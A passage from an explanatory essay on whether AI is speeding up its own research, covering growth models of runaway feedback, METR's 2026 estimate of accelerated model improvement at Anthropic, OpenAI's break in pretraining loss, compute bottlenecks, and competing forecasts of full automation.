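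The nineteenth century lacked technology that could do research. If people do all the research and their number is fixed, a doubling of technology adds no researchers, so u is 1. Even with the easier ideas, where d is 1.5, the pace falls by a third with each doubling, and the doublings take 12 months, 18 months, 27 months and so on.

Put another way, a loop that supplies its own researchers runs away if keeping up the pace through one doubling takes less than twice as much research labour. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, the labour required varies widely between fields. Keeping the density of computer chips on its usual path took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling required only about 15% more researchers. For the productivity of the whole American economy, their estimates imply that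 each doubling required eight or nine times as much research.

So chips were far above the threshold for explosive growth, but their progress did not become explosive because they could not design their own successors. The economy was far below the threshold, and its growth would not have become explosive even if the number of researchers had risen in step with productivity. AI research has no comparably long record, so nobody can look up which of the two it resembles.

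Ord adds that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence. Greater efficiency gives a company more researchers of the same quality. The company could also use those researchers to make its systems more intelligent, so the model may understate what is possible. But even unlimited cheap AI labour might do poorly at work with no clear way to score the results.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

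Equations like these assume that a system gains continuously from its own progress, but a company trains a model, uses it for research and then trains the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, and shows that it matters more than how much improvement each cycle adds.

Growth can keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1, and each turn adds the square of its current level. The level rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes 3 million on the fifth turn. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level stays finite because any finite period contains a finite number of turns. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dy/dt = y², the level reaches infinity in the time of a single turn.

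There is a final date only if the turns of the feedback loop shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series would end after four years.

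Ord thinks real loops will stop shortening well before that. A program can redesign the software around an AI model in seconds, a company needs months to develop a better way to train one, and engineers may need decades to replace the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements first. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would follow an S-curve with a steep middle, speeding up while AI takes over from people, settling at a much higher exponential rate, and finally leveling off. He does not regard this path as safe. If AI research went ten times faster and nothing else about the curve changed, each year would bring a decade's progress.

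The nineteenth-century feedback loops were slow by comparison. A railway company needed several years to raise the money for a line and build it, and it took decades to produce a generation of engineers.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on today's feedback loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked with internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

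According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of this acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found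 most informative, saying it could help competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Another explanation is that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes, that progress at OpenAI also doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length through large-scale reinforcement learning. In this technique, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's came about a year later and looks much the same on a chart. If both companies gained once from the same technique, the doubling is not evidence of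 a feedback loop. The objection is serious because the public data cannot separate the two explanations. METR had better data but cannot share them. It accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic made a more direct estimate in September 2026, calculating that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work, not of the progress. Even if Claude had done its 26% instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to have doubled, AI must also have helped people a great deal with the other 74%. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting them.

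The growth in code supports the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in a July note (METR 2026) that each researcher must therefore have become more than twice as productive. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that the other half was a strict bottleneck. If coding became instant, they could finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that the other work was less of a bottleneck than that, provided the new code is as useful as the old. One reader doubted this, writing that programmers can now try out many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. That doubt is worth taking seriously because the companies that Chen and Stratton studied wrote more code without completing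 more features.

An experiment from the summer of 2026 measured a small part of the loop. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did not improve it at all. AI was not yet cheaper than people for hard improvements of this kind. But the newer models did much better than the older ones, and companies have since released several stronger models.

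METR's figures meet the test for feedback, since AI very probably helps to produce better AI, but they do not show a runaway. A pace that has doubled once fits either half of the table above, and Ord's analysis explains why even a longer record might not show which half applies. A process that is speeding up now may slow when it meets harder problems, and one that has slowed may recover. METR was concerned enough to write in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

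### The break in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure, with a much sharper break. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

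OpenAI does not consider this an intelligence explosion. Pachocki attributes the break mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of the latest models. On LessWrong, gw gives a similar account in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. The 1919 Atlantic flight produced a similar jump, when years of steady progress in aircraft showed up all at once. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

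Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to his figures, given in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three OpenAI models had almost the same loss but scored very differently on Anthropic's capability index.

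| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but came third on the index. General indices of capability also show no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use long outputs. A model that predicts each word better may not yet reason better over thousands of words. The break in loss is therefore weaker evidence of feedback than METR's smaller estimate for Anthropic.

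### Chips, experiments and two forecasts

If AI takes over from human researchers, computing power for experiments may most likely become the scarce input, because researchers usually have to test their ideas for training models. A hundredfold increase in AI researchers might not even double the pace of research if researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, as computing may be for labour. The gain is far larger if good judgement can replace many experiments.

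The evidence gives some support to the second possibility. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though training compute grew no faster, and Kaplan credits most recent gains in AI to better methods. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research. METR saw no clear sign that a lack of chips, data or experiments would stop progress within twelve months. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's opinion changed several times as it learned more, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

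Over a longer period, companies need more chips, and therefore more factories, power stations and data centres. Here the loop looks more like the Victorian one in coal and iron. AI can help design a better chip, but somebody still has to build the plant that makes it. If chips stay scarce, all the gains have to come from software, which has limits too. Ord lists several, including a ceiling on how well a neural network can perform with a given amount of computing and a lack of training data about things people rarely write down.

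AI may also be less useful in real research than it looks in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but many research tasks can't be marked this way. This fits the doubts about METR's index, which has the same bias.

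By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the sudden run of solved problems in mathematics.

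Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, at least a decade later than the date Patel thinks most likely. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

AI's work in mathematics is good evidence that it can have ideas that experts missed, but weaker evidence of how fast AI companies could test such ideas. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche is conceivable in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He concedes that this field relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but replies that researchers have often overlooked simple improvements for years. If many of those remain, Patel could be right for a while even if experiments are a bottleneck. Otherwise, something like Erdil's date is more plausible.

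### Which assumptions the evidence can settle

Fisher and Severini argued in January 2025 that disputes like this one are mostly about philosophical assumptions concerning history and technological change, rather than about the machines. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. In their view, the two camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside a living body, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Experts on AI have no special authority on such questions. Geoffrey Hinton has himself attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament.

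The evidence from 2026 has gone furthest towards settling the question about intelligence. AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not. Philosophers can still dispute whether a machine understands a theorem, but a feedback loop requires only that the machine do the work. It is therefore no longer reasonable to dismiss an intelligence explosion by arguing that machines can't do original research.

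Evidence from a single year can test forecasts with near dates, but it can't settle how far ahead people should predict. Patel's expectations for AI researchers will have come true or failed by about the end of 2028. Erdil's median will take much longer to judge, and because the forecast includes a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, an early explosion would not refute it outright.

The path of technology is the hardest of the three to predict. METR's findings are evidence that progress in AI can speed up, but they do not support the assumption that it must keep accelerating. Growth in American patents slowed sharply in the late nineteenth century. Extending the trend from 1840 to 1870 would have predicted about 320,000 patents in 1900, but the actual number was about 25,000.

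Expecting a technological transformation can also change its course. Fisher and Severini point out that people who expect one have a reason to race for it, which brings in money and talent. British investors in the 1840s similarly backed so many railways that companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. Money can speed up a feedback loop for a time, but it does not change how quickly ideas become harder to find.

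A company could, at least in principle, measure that difficulty by recording how much research labour and computing each new gain takes, and how much time passes between generations of models. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report the time between generations.
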